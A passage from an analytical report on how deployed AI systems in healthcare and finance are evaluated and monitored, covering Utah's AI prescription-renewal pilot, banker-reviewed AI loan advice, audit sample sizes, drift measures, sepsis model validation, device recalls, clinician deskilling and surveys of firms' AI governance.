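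Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events in the trial to the tool. If the reviewers could recognise harms the tool had caused, finding none among 4,693 patients would put the rate of such harms below about 1 in 1,560 by the 3/*n* rule. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their summary, but their statement later in the paper that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms is the better guide. At four cents a patient, the tool is cheap to keep running while Penda collects more evidence.

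### People and software reviewing the same record

Cancer centres search patients' records for people eligible to join trials of new treatments. When they miss someone, usually nobody notices. Researchers at Emory University's Winship Cancer Institute compared staff alone, AI alone and staff with AI on this task, and published the results in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. According to *Human-AI Teams Outperform Both Humans and AI Alone*, a summary on the news site Intelligibberish, staff with AI were the most accurate. They missed fewer eligible patients and wrongly selected fewer ineligible ones than staff alone.

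This is better than the usual result in Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews, where people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The reason may be that checking is easy here. If the software reports that a tumour has a certain mutation, a reviewer can look for it in the pathology report, but there may be no such document for checking a doubtful diagnosis.

The staff were no faster with AI, so buying the system would not save a centre labour. Ravi Parikh, who co-led the study, estimated that a busy centre could screen 10 to 20 more patients a week. The trial can't confirm that estimate, because it used old records with known answers and didn't change anyone's care. In daily work, staff would also have to work with records that are incomplete or still changing.

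### Investment advice with a banker's name on it

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The study examined what a banker adds to AI advice, in producing it and then in persuading customers to follow it.

Researchers trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Its predictions were right for 73% of loans that were not in its training data. Then 27 experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, once before and once after seeing the model's risk rating. The bankers made the final recommendation on each loan, and the researchers paid them for correct ones.

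The bankers' final recommendations differed from the model's in 30% of cases. Their average accuracy was three percentage points lower than the model's, a difference that could be due to chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so every disagreement either corrected an error or introduced one. The bankers must therefore have introduced about as many errors as they corrected. A manager who saw only the 30% override rate might have concluded that the review was working well.

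In the second stage, the researchers recruited customers in two branches and gave each one €100 to invest, or not, in each of ten loans. The customers decided once without advice and again with it, and at least one in ten received the real proceeds of one of their decisions. The analysis covers 130 customers in three groups:

- The first received the model's advice and knew that it came from AI.
- The second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and knew this.
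- The third received the same advice as the second, but the researchers described it as coming from a banker and did not mention AI.

Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow advice if a banker had worked on it than if it came from AI alone. Differences in the advice don't fully explain this, because on the four loans where both sources gave identical advice, 79% of decisions matched the banker's advice and 68% matched the AI's. Results for a banker alone and a banker with AI didn't differ significantly, so customers seem to have valued the banker rather than the combination. The banker's effect was largest for riskier loans, at 21 points, and uncertain for safer ones.

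Yang and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 100 people, in which everyone received the same advice and learned that it was right about 70% of the time. They conclude from both experiments that a banker's involvement makes people more comfortable with the advice, rather than making them think it is better.

Customers who received the banker's advice had payoffs about 45% higher than those who received advice from AI alone. They gained from the extra trust because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Suppose a banker's involvement leads 15 more customers in every 100 to follow a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. If 70% of recommendations are right, ten or eleven of those customers benefit and four or five lose. If a recession makes the model less reliable and only 40% are right, six benefit and nine lose. Yang and colleagues similarly warn about settings where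 AI predictions are unreliable.

The danger is greater because customers can't see how much checking the banker did. A bank could cut its review from ten minutes to ten seconds, and customers would probably trust the advice just as much. Similarly, a credit committee could check an AI-written memo less carefully because an officer has signed it. A bank could tell customers what the banker checked, but the experiment did not test whether this would make them more careful.

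The customers were also investing money the researchers had given them, and people may be more careful with their own savings. The experiment does not show how well bank staff handle other kinds of AI output, such as fraud alerts or the credit scores they are allowed to override.

### Staged release in Utah

A firm can also have people check every output at first, then fewer as evidence builds up. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot with Doctronic follows this plan.

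Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes a chatbot for prescription renewals. Patients prove who they are and answer questions about symptoms, other drugs and changes in health. The software also checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't issue new prescriptions or renew controlled drugs.

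The pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems describes three phases of review. Doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then carry out a monthly review. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same two numbers. But Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the second phase will cover only 10% of cases.

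These differences affect how much the pilot can prove. The 1.2% bound for 250 clean reviews holds for each drug class only if doctors review 250 renewals in each class; if they review 250 across all drugs, it holds only for the overall mix. The software can renew 191 drugs, so each would get one or two reviews on average, which is almost no evidence about any particular drug. In the second phase, 1,000 clean reviews would support a rate below 0.3%, but a clean 10% sample of 1,000 cases would support only a rate below 3%.

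### What the Utah reviews have found

In the first five months of the pilot, doctors who reviewed Doctronic's recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them, Fierce Healthcare reports. Before the launch, Doctronic's own data showed that its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the drop is a good argument for checking every case at the start.

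When the first doctor did not approve a renewal and asked for more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. This second figure is biased in the software's favour because only disputed renewals got a second review, and a second doctor might also have objected to some that the first had approved. Even 97% is too low for the 3/*n* rule to apply. If doctors disputed eight of 250 renewals, they could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate of disputed renewals is below about 5.7%.

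A disagreement between a doctor and the software is not always an error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, states that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. This is reassuring about ordinary differences of opinion, but it is weaker evidence about dangerous mistakes. Two doctors may disagree over whether a patient needs a check-up, while the software may miss a drug interaction that both would have caught.

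The software referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. That would be convenient for patients, but the additional renewals would be cases that the tested version had declined to approve. The count for those cases should therefore start again from zero.

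Legion, another company in Utah's programme, has explicit pass marks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilots, requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, are both below the first pass mark. The table shows what passing would prove about how often doctors disagree with the software.

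| Stage | Most disagreements allowed | 95% upper bound with that many | Upper bound with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests, reviewed before dispensing | 4 | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Next 1,000 requests, reviewed afterwards | 9 | 1.6% | 0.3% |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass the first test by luck about one time in eight. It would almost never pass the second, larger test, but by then patients may already be taking the drugs. Utah could reduce that risk by making the first batch larger, but this would take more of doctors' time.

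### What the reviewing doctors cannot see

One weakness of these reviews is that Doctronic employs the doctors, though the state has begun an independent evaluation. A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If that information is incomplete, the software and the doctor can make the same mistake, and the case counts as an agreement.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a pharmacy record may not show: recent blood tests, a new diagnosis of kidney disease, a pregnancy, or a hospital doctor's decision to stop the drug. Suppose a hospital took a patient off a blood pressure tablet last month because it was causing dizzy spells. The prescription may still look active, and the patient could get another 90 days' supply if they don't mention the hospital visit.

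The office considered requiring access to the patient's full record, but recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share it and record why any decline. It argued mainly that ordinary renewals are often based on no more information. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing history alone, and busy clinics approve requests from a queue with little review. Doctronic's drug list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The comparison with ordinary renewals is fair, and many patients would otherwise go without their medicine. But the office concedes that missing information matters most for patients with long-term illness, whom the pilot serves.

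It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and asking patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each renewal. It recommended that Doctronic drop a clause in its terms of service stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Dropping the clause could improve safety as much as another batch of reviews, because it would give the company a financial reason to look for its own errors.

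In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state declined, partly because doctors were still approving every renewal, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains. The American College of Physicians has objected to the later phases, arguing that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

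About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it also had no robust evidence of benefit. Doctors were still approving every renewal about seven months in, so the results published by then can't show what happens when the software acts alone. The programme has still grown, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots with four companies and reports that two large health systems have signed on.

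To find errors that both the software and the reviewers make, Utah would have to follow patients after their renewals and count hospital admissions and drug reactions, much as the Swedish researchers waited two years to count interval cancers. It would also need a comparison group of similar patients who renewed through their own doctors, because some people on long-term medication will be hospitalized whoever approves the prescription.

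## Observation of deployed systems: monitoring, drift and recalls

Most firms will never run a trial like those in Sweden or Kenya, so after release they learn about a system mainly by monitoring it. If they check enough outputs, they can detect a rise in the error rate, but they usually can't tell what caused it. The easiest measures to collect, such as how often staff edit a draft, reveal little about the errors staff miss.

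### From log to rollback

Suppose a hospital's AI scribe drafts 5,000 visit notes a week. The hospital first needs a log of every draft, the final note and the person who signed it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the model version, the settings and the prompt templates (standing instructions sent with each request), and when each one changed. If the hospital discovers a run of bad follow-up plans, it can then find out which version wrote them and which other patients that version affected.

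The next step is a sampled audit, in which staff check randomly chosen notes against the recordings. The notes have to be chosen at random because doctors complain only about the errors they notice. In the pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes. This is cheap, but a doctor who missed an error when signing a note may well miss it again.

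Staff can also compare some systems' predictions with later outcomes. For example, they can check default scores against actual defaults and sepsis alarms against actual cases of sepsis, but visit notes have no equivalent outcome to check against.

The hospital should decide in advance which results require action. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, recommends preset triggers for human escalation or for *rollback*, a return to an earlier version. For example, the hospital might report an audited error rate of 2% to its safety committee, and switch the scribe off the same day if the rate is 5%. The hospital should also prepare for rollback, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old version.

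There is no settled practice for monitoring deployed AI systems. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, they describe validated methods as "nascent" and list how often to monitor as an open question.

### How many outputs to audit

Suppose 1% of the scribe's notes normally contain a serious error, and the hospital wants to notice if the rate doubles. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the rise. If *p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one, the number of notes to audit is

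*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. The hospital needs to check about 800 notes, which takes four weeks at 200 a week. It should expect 8 errors among 800 notes at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If it acts when it finds 13 or more errors, it has about an 81% chance of catching the doubling and a 6% chance of a false alarm. The scribe will write 20,000 notes in those four weeks, and if its error rate has doubled, they will contain 200 extra serious errors.

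| Rise in error rate | Notes to audit | Time at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | Under a week |
| 1% to 2% | 800 | 4 weeks |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,000 | 40 weeks |

These figures assume that auditors find every error. If they find only half, the error rate they measure rises from 0.5% to 1%, and detecting that rise takes about 1,600 notes.

A *control chart* can reveal a sudden failure sooner. Staff plot each week's error rate on a graph with one line at the normal rate and another at a limit that chance alone would rarely cross, usually three standard deviations from the normal rate. With 200 notes and a normal rate of 1%, the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99/200), or 0.7 percentage points. The upper limit is therefore 3.1%, so seven or more errors in a week would cross it.

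If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the hospital has about an 87% chance of crossing the chart's limit in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 2%, the chance is 11% each week, and crossing the limit takes nine weeks on average. False alarms occur about once every four years. A hospital could use the chart to catch sudden failures and a running four-week total to catch slower ones.

### Changes in who applies

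Audits take staff time, so firms also track inputs and scores, which software can count. Lenders commonly use the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares current applicants with those at validation. The bank sorts applicants into bands. If *q* is a band's share at validation and *P* its share now, the index adds up the following for all bands:

PSI = Σ (*P* − *q*) × ln(*P*/*q*)

| Risk band | At validation | Now | Contribution to PSI |
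|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. A bank that followed this rule would do nothing here, although the share of high-risk applicants has risen by half. If that share had doubled to 40% and the low-risk share had fallen to 30%, the PSI would be 0.24, which the rule still counts as a small change.

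The rule also ignores the number of applicants. With ten bands and 100 applicants a month, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, so a small bank would exceed 0.1 in roughly a third of months even if nothing had changed. The review cites researchers who propose replacing the rule with statistical limits that depend on sample size. It also notes that the index becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two groups.

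The PSI can't detect every kind of drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *covariate shift*, a change in the population, from *concept drift*, a change in how people's characteristics relate to the outcome. In a recession, the same mix of applicants might default twice as often. The PSI would stay at zero even though the bank's score now badly underestimated the risk of default.

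### Outcomes that come late or never

A bank can find concept drift by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones. If it counts defaults within 12 months, it doesn't learn until January 2027 how the loans it made in January 2026 turned out, and by then it has made another year's loans using the same score. Missed first payments give an earlier warning, though a borrower may miss one for reasons that have little to do with long-term risk.

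The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so its records may look fine even if its score has started to lead it to reject sound companies. The bank could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but it has few other ways to measure how often it wrongly rejects applicants. Fraud detection has a similar gap, since the bank may learn that a blocked payment was genuine only if the customer complains.

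There is little public evidence on how much banks' live credit and fraud models drift. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes tracking the covariance between a system's decisions and their costs, which a firm can calculate without seeing inside the model. Its fraud-model example uses synthetic data, so it shows that a firm could run such a monitor but doesn't measure how often real fraud models drift.

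Healthcare has some direct measurements of deployed models. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that hospitals monitored for 19 weeks after release. Its *AUC* varied between 0.66 and 0.74, though some of that variation may be due to chance. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

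Vendors can also change the model itself. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose returns change after its vendor upgrades a language model. No alert goes off, because no single component has broken. A firm can look for such changes by running the same set of past cases through the system every week. A model may answer the same question differently each time, as Rao and colleagues point out, so the firm has to compare overall results rather than single answers.

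A firm can also run its own copy of a model. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital that put the model Qwen3-235B on its own servers. In a one-month pilot, 28 physicians had 482 conversations with it. The hospital can decide when the model changes, but it has to do the testing and maintenance that a vendor might otherwise do.

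### Drafts with no single right answer

A patient's message can have many good replies, so an AI draft that differs greatly from the reply a clinician sends is not necessarily bad. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) measured how much the replies of two competent people can differ. The Dartmouth researchers collected 146,000 patient messages with clinicians' replies. They used 144,000 for training and built three test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest.

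For each test message, a language model estimated how much a clinician would have to add to and delete from an AI draft to match a reply that a clinician had written. On a set of 100 partly synthetic messages, the best models would have cut editing by 25% to 26%. Several clinicians had replied to 40 of those messages, and using one clinician's reply as another's draft would have cut editing by only 24%. A hospital that judged drafts by the amount of editing would therefore rate a competent clinician's draft about as poorly as the AI's.

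Comparing the types of content was more informative. Across the test sets, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions or training did so in 2% of their drafts. The models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians. In an example from Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

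The paper states that the hospital network does not allow the AI models to handle live messages, although the university's announcement describes a patient portal that uses AI to draft replies. The study was therefore a bench test on real messages rather than an audit of a working system. It can't show how clinicians edit drafts when they are busy, or which errors they would send.

### What edits and overrides reveal

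UC Davis Health is studying whether edit rates could help it monitor its AI scribe, since the vendor can supply them automatically. Its pilot, in which physicians rated 356 AI-drafted visit notes, gives reason for caution. Taylor and colleagues report that ear, nose and throat doctors changed a median of 34% of the words in their drafts, compared with 8% in family practice. Yet the ear, nose and throat doctors found nothing of concern in the 26 drafts they rated, while some family practice drafts scored badly. These specialists may have been adding detail from their field or rewriting for style, but only three took part, so the comparison is weak evidence.

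Many of the edits clinicians make to AI-drafted notes correct facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians most often changed orders, such as laboratory tests (40.0%), followed by symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%), and rarely changed language style (7.2%). A hospital can use such edits to learn what its AI scribe tends to get wrong, but only for the errors that someone noticed. Changes over time in how much a doctor edits may be more useful than the average amount. If a doctor who used to change 20% of the words suddenly changes 2%, and the scribe has not been updated, the hospital should audit that doctor's notes.

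Override rates are ambiguous in the same way. If staff rightly override 5% of a system's recommendations, the system may be wrong 5% of the time with staff catching every error, or wrong 15% of the time with staff catching a third of the errors.

An independent audit can tell these cases apart. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics where a language model advised clinicians in 2024. The physicians found hallucinations in 3.4% of the records and actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those 115, the harmful advice appeared in the final record. Clinicians therefore kept at most 42% of the harmful advice out of the final records, which is within the range of a third to a half suggested by the laboratory experiments.

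The tool also did some good. In 118 records, the clinician's first version contained a risk that was fully removed in the final version. That is more than the 67 records with harmful advice, but these counts don't reflect how serious each risk was. Clinicians who expect a second opinion may also write rougher first versions than they would without the tool.

Few audits seem to measure which errors clinicians catch. *From authoring to editing* concludes that the published evidence on AI scribes does not show how well clinicians review the notes, or whether they review them at all.

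A hospital that uses several AI tools could audit them together. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring general capabilities, such as summarising, instead of each task separately. Suppose four tools use the same model to summarise records, and the hospital audits 50 summaries a week from each. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% in all four, pooling the results lets the hospital detect the change in four weeks instead of 16. But if only one tool gets worse, the pooled rate rises to only 1.25%, so the hospital should also check each tool's results.

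### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a model that warns of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside checks, including a well-known one in 2021, found that it often worked poorly. Its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

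One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so some warnings gave them no new information. The model may have performed poorly in those hospitals from the first day, so this was not necessarily drift. Testing it on local patients before launch could have revealed the problem.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version sent alerts to staff while the old one calculated scores in the background. The new version had a higher AUC at all four, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

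The table shows how it performed when the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. They left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using scores that early. The last row counts those patients as missed cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
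| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold, it would have missed many more cases of sepsis. The results also depend on what counts as a correct alert. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within four hours, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case.

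Treatment can distort these figures in both directions. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as false. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing, so an alert that prompts those orders could become more likely to count as correct.

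The alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which gives doctors time to help. But the study had no comparison group without alerts, so it can't show whether they saved lives or otherwise helped patients. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

### Recalls and injury reports

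A maker may recall a device that fails badly enough. A recall can mean correcting the software rather than withdrawing the device. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices on the US market. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

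Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports testing devices on patients before sale, but the evidence has become less clear. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices and found that makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other features, it estimated that a typical device's risk of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around each figure was much larger than the difference between them.

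Recalls are also a poor measure of AI errors. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware but 2.1% of software sold alone, so some of the faults may have been unrelated to AI. A maker can also fix software through an ordinary update without calling it a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. More hospitals may also use these companies' devices and so find more faults.

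Injury reports are even harder to interpret. Babic and colleagues examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports about them to the FDA between 2010 and 2023. More than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, mainly a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and a blood glucose app. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports were filed under "death", but neither contained any sign that the device had caused the death.

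The database doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the reports. It also has no suitable category for drift. If a model gradually misses more cancers in one group of patients, there may be no single malfunction to report. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports for only 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. The lack of reports about the others doesn't show that they are safe.

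### Whether doctors lose skill

Monitoring the AI alone can miss changes in the people who use it. The best-known evidence that clinicians may lose skill comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reports. At four centres, 19 experienced doctors started using software that points out possible growths. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

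The timing fits a loss of skill, but other things changed too. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose skill in three months. After AI was introduced, doctors did 648 of the colonoscopies without it. If they tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have growths, the detection rate without AI could fall even if their skills were unchanged.

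In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job when software takes over one task. They consider this harmful only if hospitals allow a decline in the skills doctors need to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They added that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit.

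A later Norwegian study found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
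| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after AI than before it (95% confidence interval 24% lower to 12% higher), in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients. The Polish estimate, 31% lower odds, lies outside that range. This is evidence against a large general effect, though a small loss of skill remains possible. The evidence is limited because the two studies measured different growths and the Norwegian study had no group of doctors who never used AI.

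Hospitals can check whether their doctors' unaided performance falls after AI is introduced. van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice without it. If a hospital chose the days without AI at random, doctors couldn't reserve the software for particular patients. With the same chances of a false alarm and of detecting a real fall as in the scribe audit, the hospital would need about 650 unaided colonoscopies before the introduction and 650 after it to detect a fall as large as the Polish one. To learn whether AI had caused the fall, the hospital would also need to compare these results with those of similar doctors who had not yet started using the software. It could do this by introducing the software in one clinic at a time.

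## Surveys: how many organisations have these controls

Nearly all the large organisations that answer surveys about AI have an AI policy, but fewer check how their AI performs in use. Among British financial firms in 2026, 94% had firmwide AI rules, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. US hospitals report more checking, mostly of predictive models rather than tools that write text. The published results contain no error rates, so they don't show how well the controls work.

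### British financial firms in 2024

The best baseline is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. It covers 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, but reports no response rate. Three quarters of the firms used AI.

The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their uses of AI and full autonomy in 2%. These are shares of uses, not decisions, so a fraud filter that blocks thousands of payments a day counts the same as a tool that sorts a few job applications.

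The regulators also asked firms how well they understood the AI they used. Only 34% reported "complete understanding", while 46% reported "partial understanding", mainly because they used models bought from vendors. Both answers are hard to interpret because a firm may not realise that it doesn't know how its system fails.

The regulators gave firms a list of 16 governance arrangements and asked which ones they used for AI. Of the firms using AI, 84% had someone accountable for their AI framework and 82% had a framework, principles or guidelines. More than half reported using nine or more of the 16. Most firms also named at least three people or groups as accountable for AI, which could lead each to expect another to catch a mistake.

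When the regulators asked about metrics for monitoring how well models work, 88% of AI users named accuracy or related measures, such as the share of real fraud cases a model catches. A firm could give that answer even if it measured accuracy only once, before launch, or only for its fraud model. The 88% is also weak evidence about whether firms check written drafts, because large language models and similar general-purpose systems made up only 17% of uses at the time.

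### The 2026 survey

The regulators repeated the survey in July 2026. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) explains that it was voluntary and open to all firms, so there is no meaningful response rate. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms replied and 105 completed the full version. AI use had risen to 86%, though the regulators warn against comparing the results directly with the earlier survey because the mix of firms and the survey's scope had changed.

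Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents. The table shows how much freedom these firms gave their agents. A firm could report more than one kind of agent.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within fixed rules | 46% |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little live human involvement | 2% |

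The last row is about two firms. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of the most sensitive jobs, such as making payments or approving outcomes for customers. Most firms therefore still rely on a person to decide, and the survey doesn't show how many errors that person catches.

The most useful finding is the gap between policy and monitoring. Of the 105 firms that finished the survey, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and the same was true of periodic reviews and tests for data leaks. If 53 of them monitored their systems, the share among all 196 firms could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, depending on the 91 that didn't finish.

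Generative AI made up 56% of the systems that firms reported, but the monitoring figure covers all types of AI. A bank that has tracked its default score for years could truthfully report ongoing monitoring even if it has never checked a sample of AI-written credit memos.

Vendors supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. Only 24% of firms said they understood vendors' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' assurances, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times. So for many important systems, firms' confidence in their controls depends largely on what vendors tell them.

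These figures probably don't apply to small firms, because the respondents to the regulators' 2024 survey seem to be mostly firms large enough to afford a risk department. About 75% of them used AI, compared with 21% of firms in finance and real estate in an official survey from early 2025, cited in the British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. Across the economy, adoption was more than twice as high in larger firms as in smaller ones.

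### An 88% from LinkedIn

A US poll of finance professionals, run by Aldridge and Krawciw on LinkedIn in May 2026, gave a much bleaker figure, with 88% reporting no operational governance framework for agentic AI. None said they were unaware of agentic AI in their "institution or industry".

Some of the 88% may work for firms that have no agents to govern, because someone who had only read about agents at other banks would also count as aware. The wording therefore doesn't support Aldridge and Krawciw's interpretation that nearly everyone polled knew of agents in their own firm.

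The sample is also weak. LinkedIn users chose whether to answer, and Aldridge and Krawciw don't give the number of respondents with the result. They argue that people who follow AI closely were more likely to take part, so the true gap is probably wider. It could equally be narrower, if people annoyed by their firm's lack of rules were more likely to vote. The poll also counted people rather than firms, so a trader who had never heard of the risk department's procedures would have answered "none". The result is better evidence that staff don't know of any working process than that 88% of firms lack one.

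Their other source, the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest US money managers, is more reliable because firms have legal reasons to be accurate in them. Of the 100 firms, 75 disclosed using AI, and 24 of those 75 (32%) also disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some firms may have a policy and not mention it, so 32% is a minimum for the 75. The figure counts written policies and does not measure monitoring.

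### US insurers

State insurance regulators surveyed insurers through their joint body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. They used their legal powers to examine insurers, so the companies they selected had to answer and the results didn't depend on who volunteered. The regulators found that 88% of 193 car insurers, 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161 life insurers used AI, planned to use it or planned to explore it. The shares would be lower if they counted only companies already using AI.

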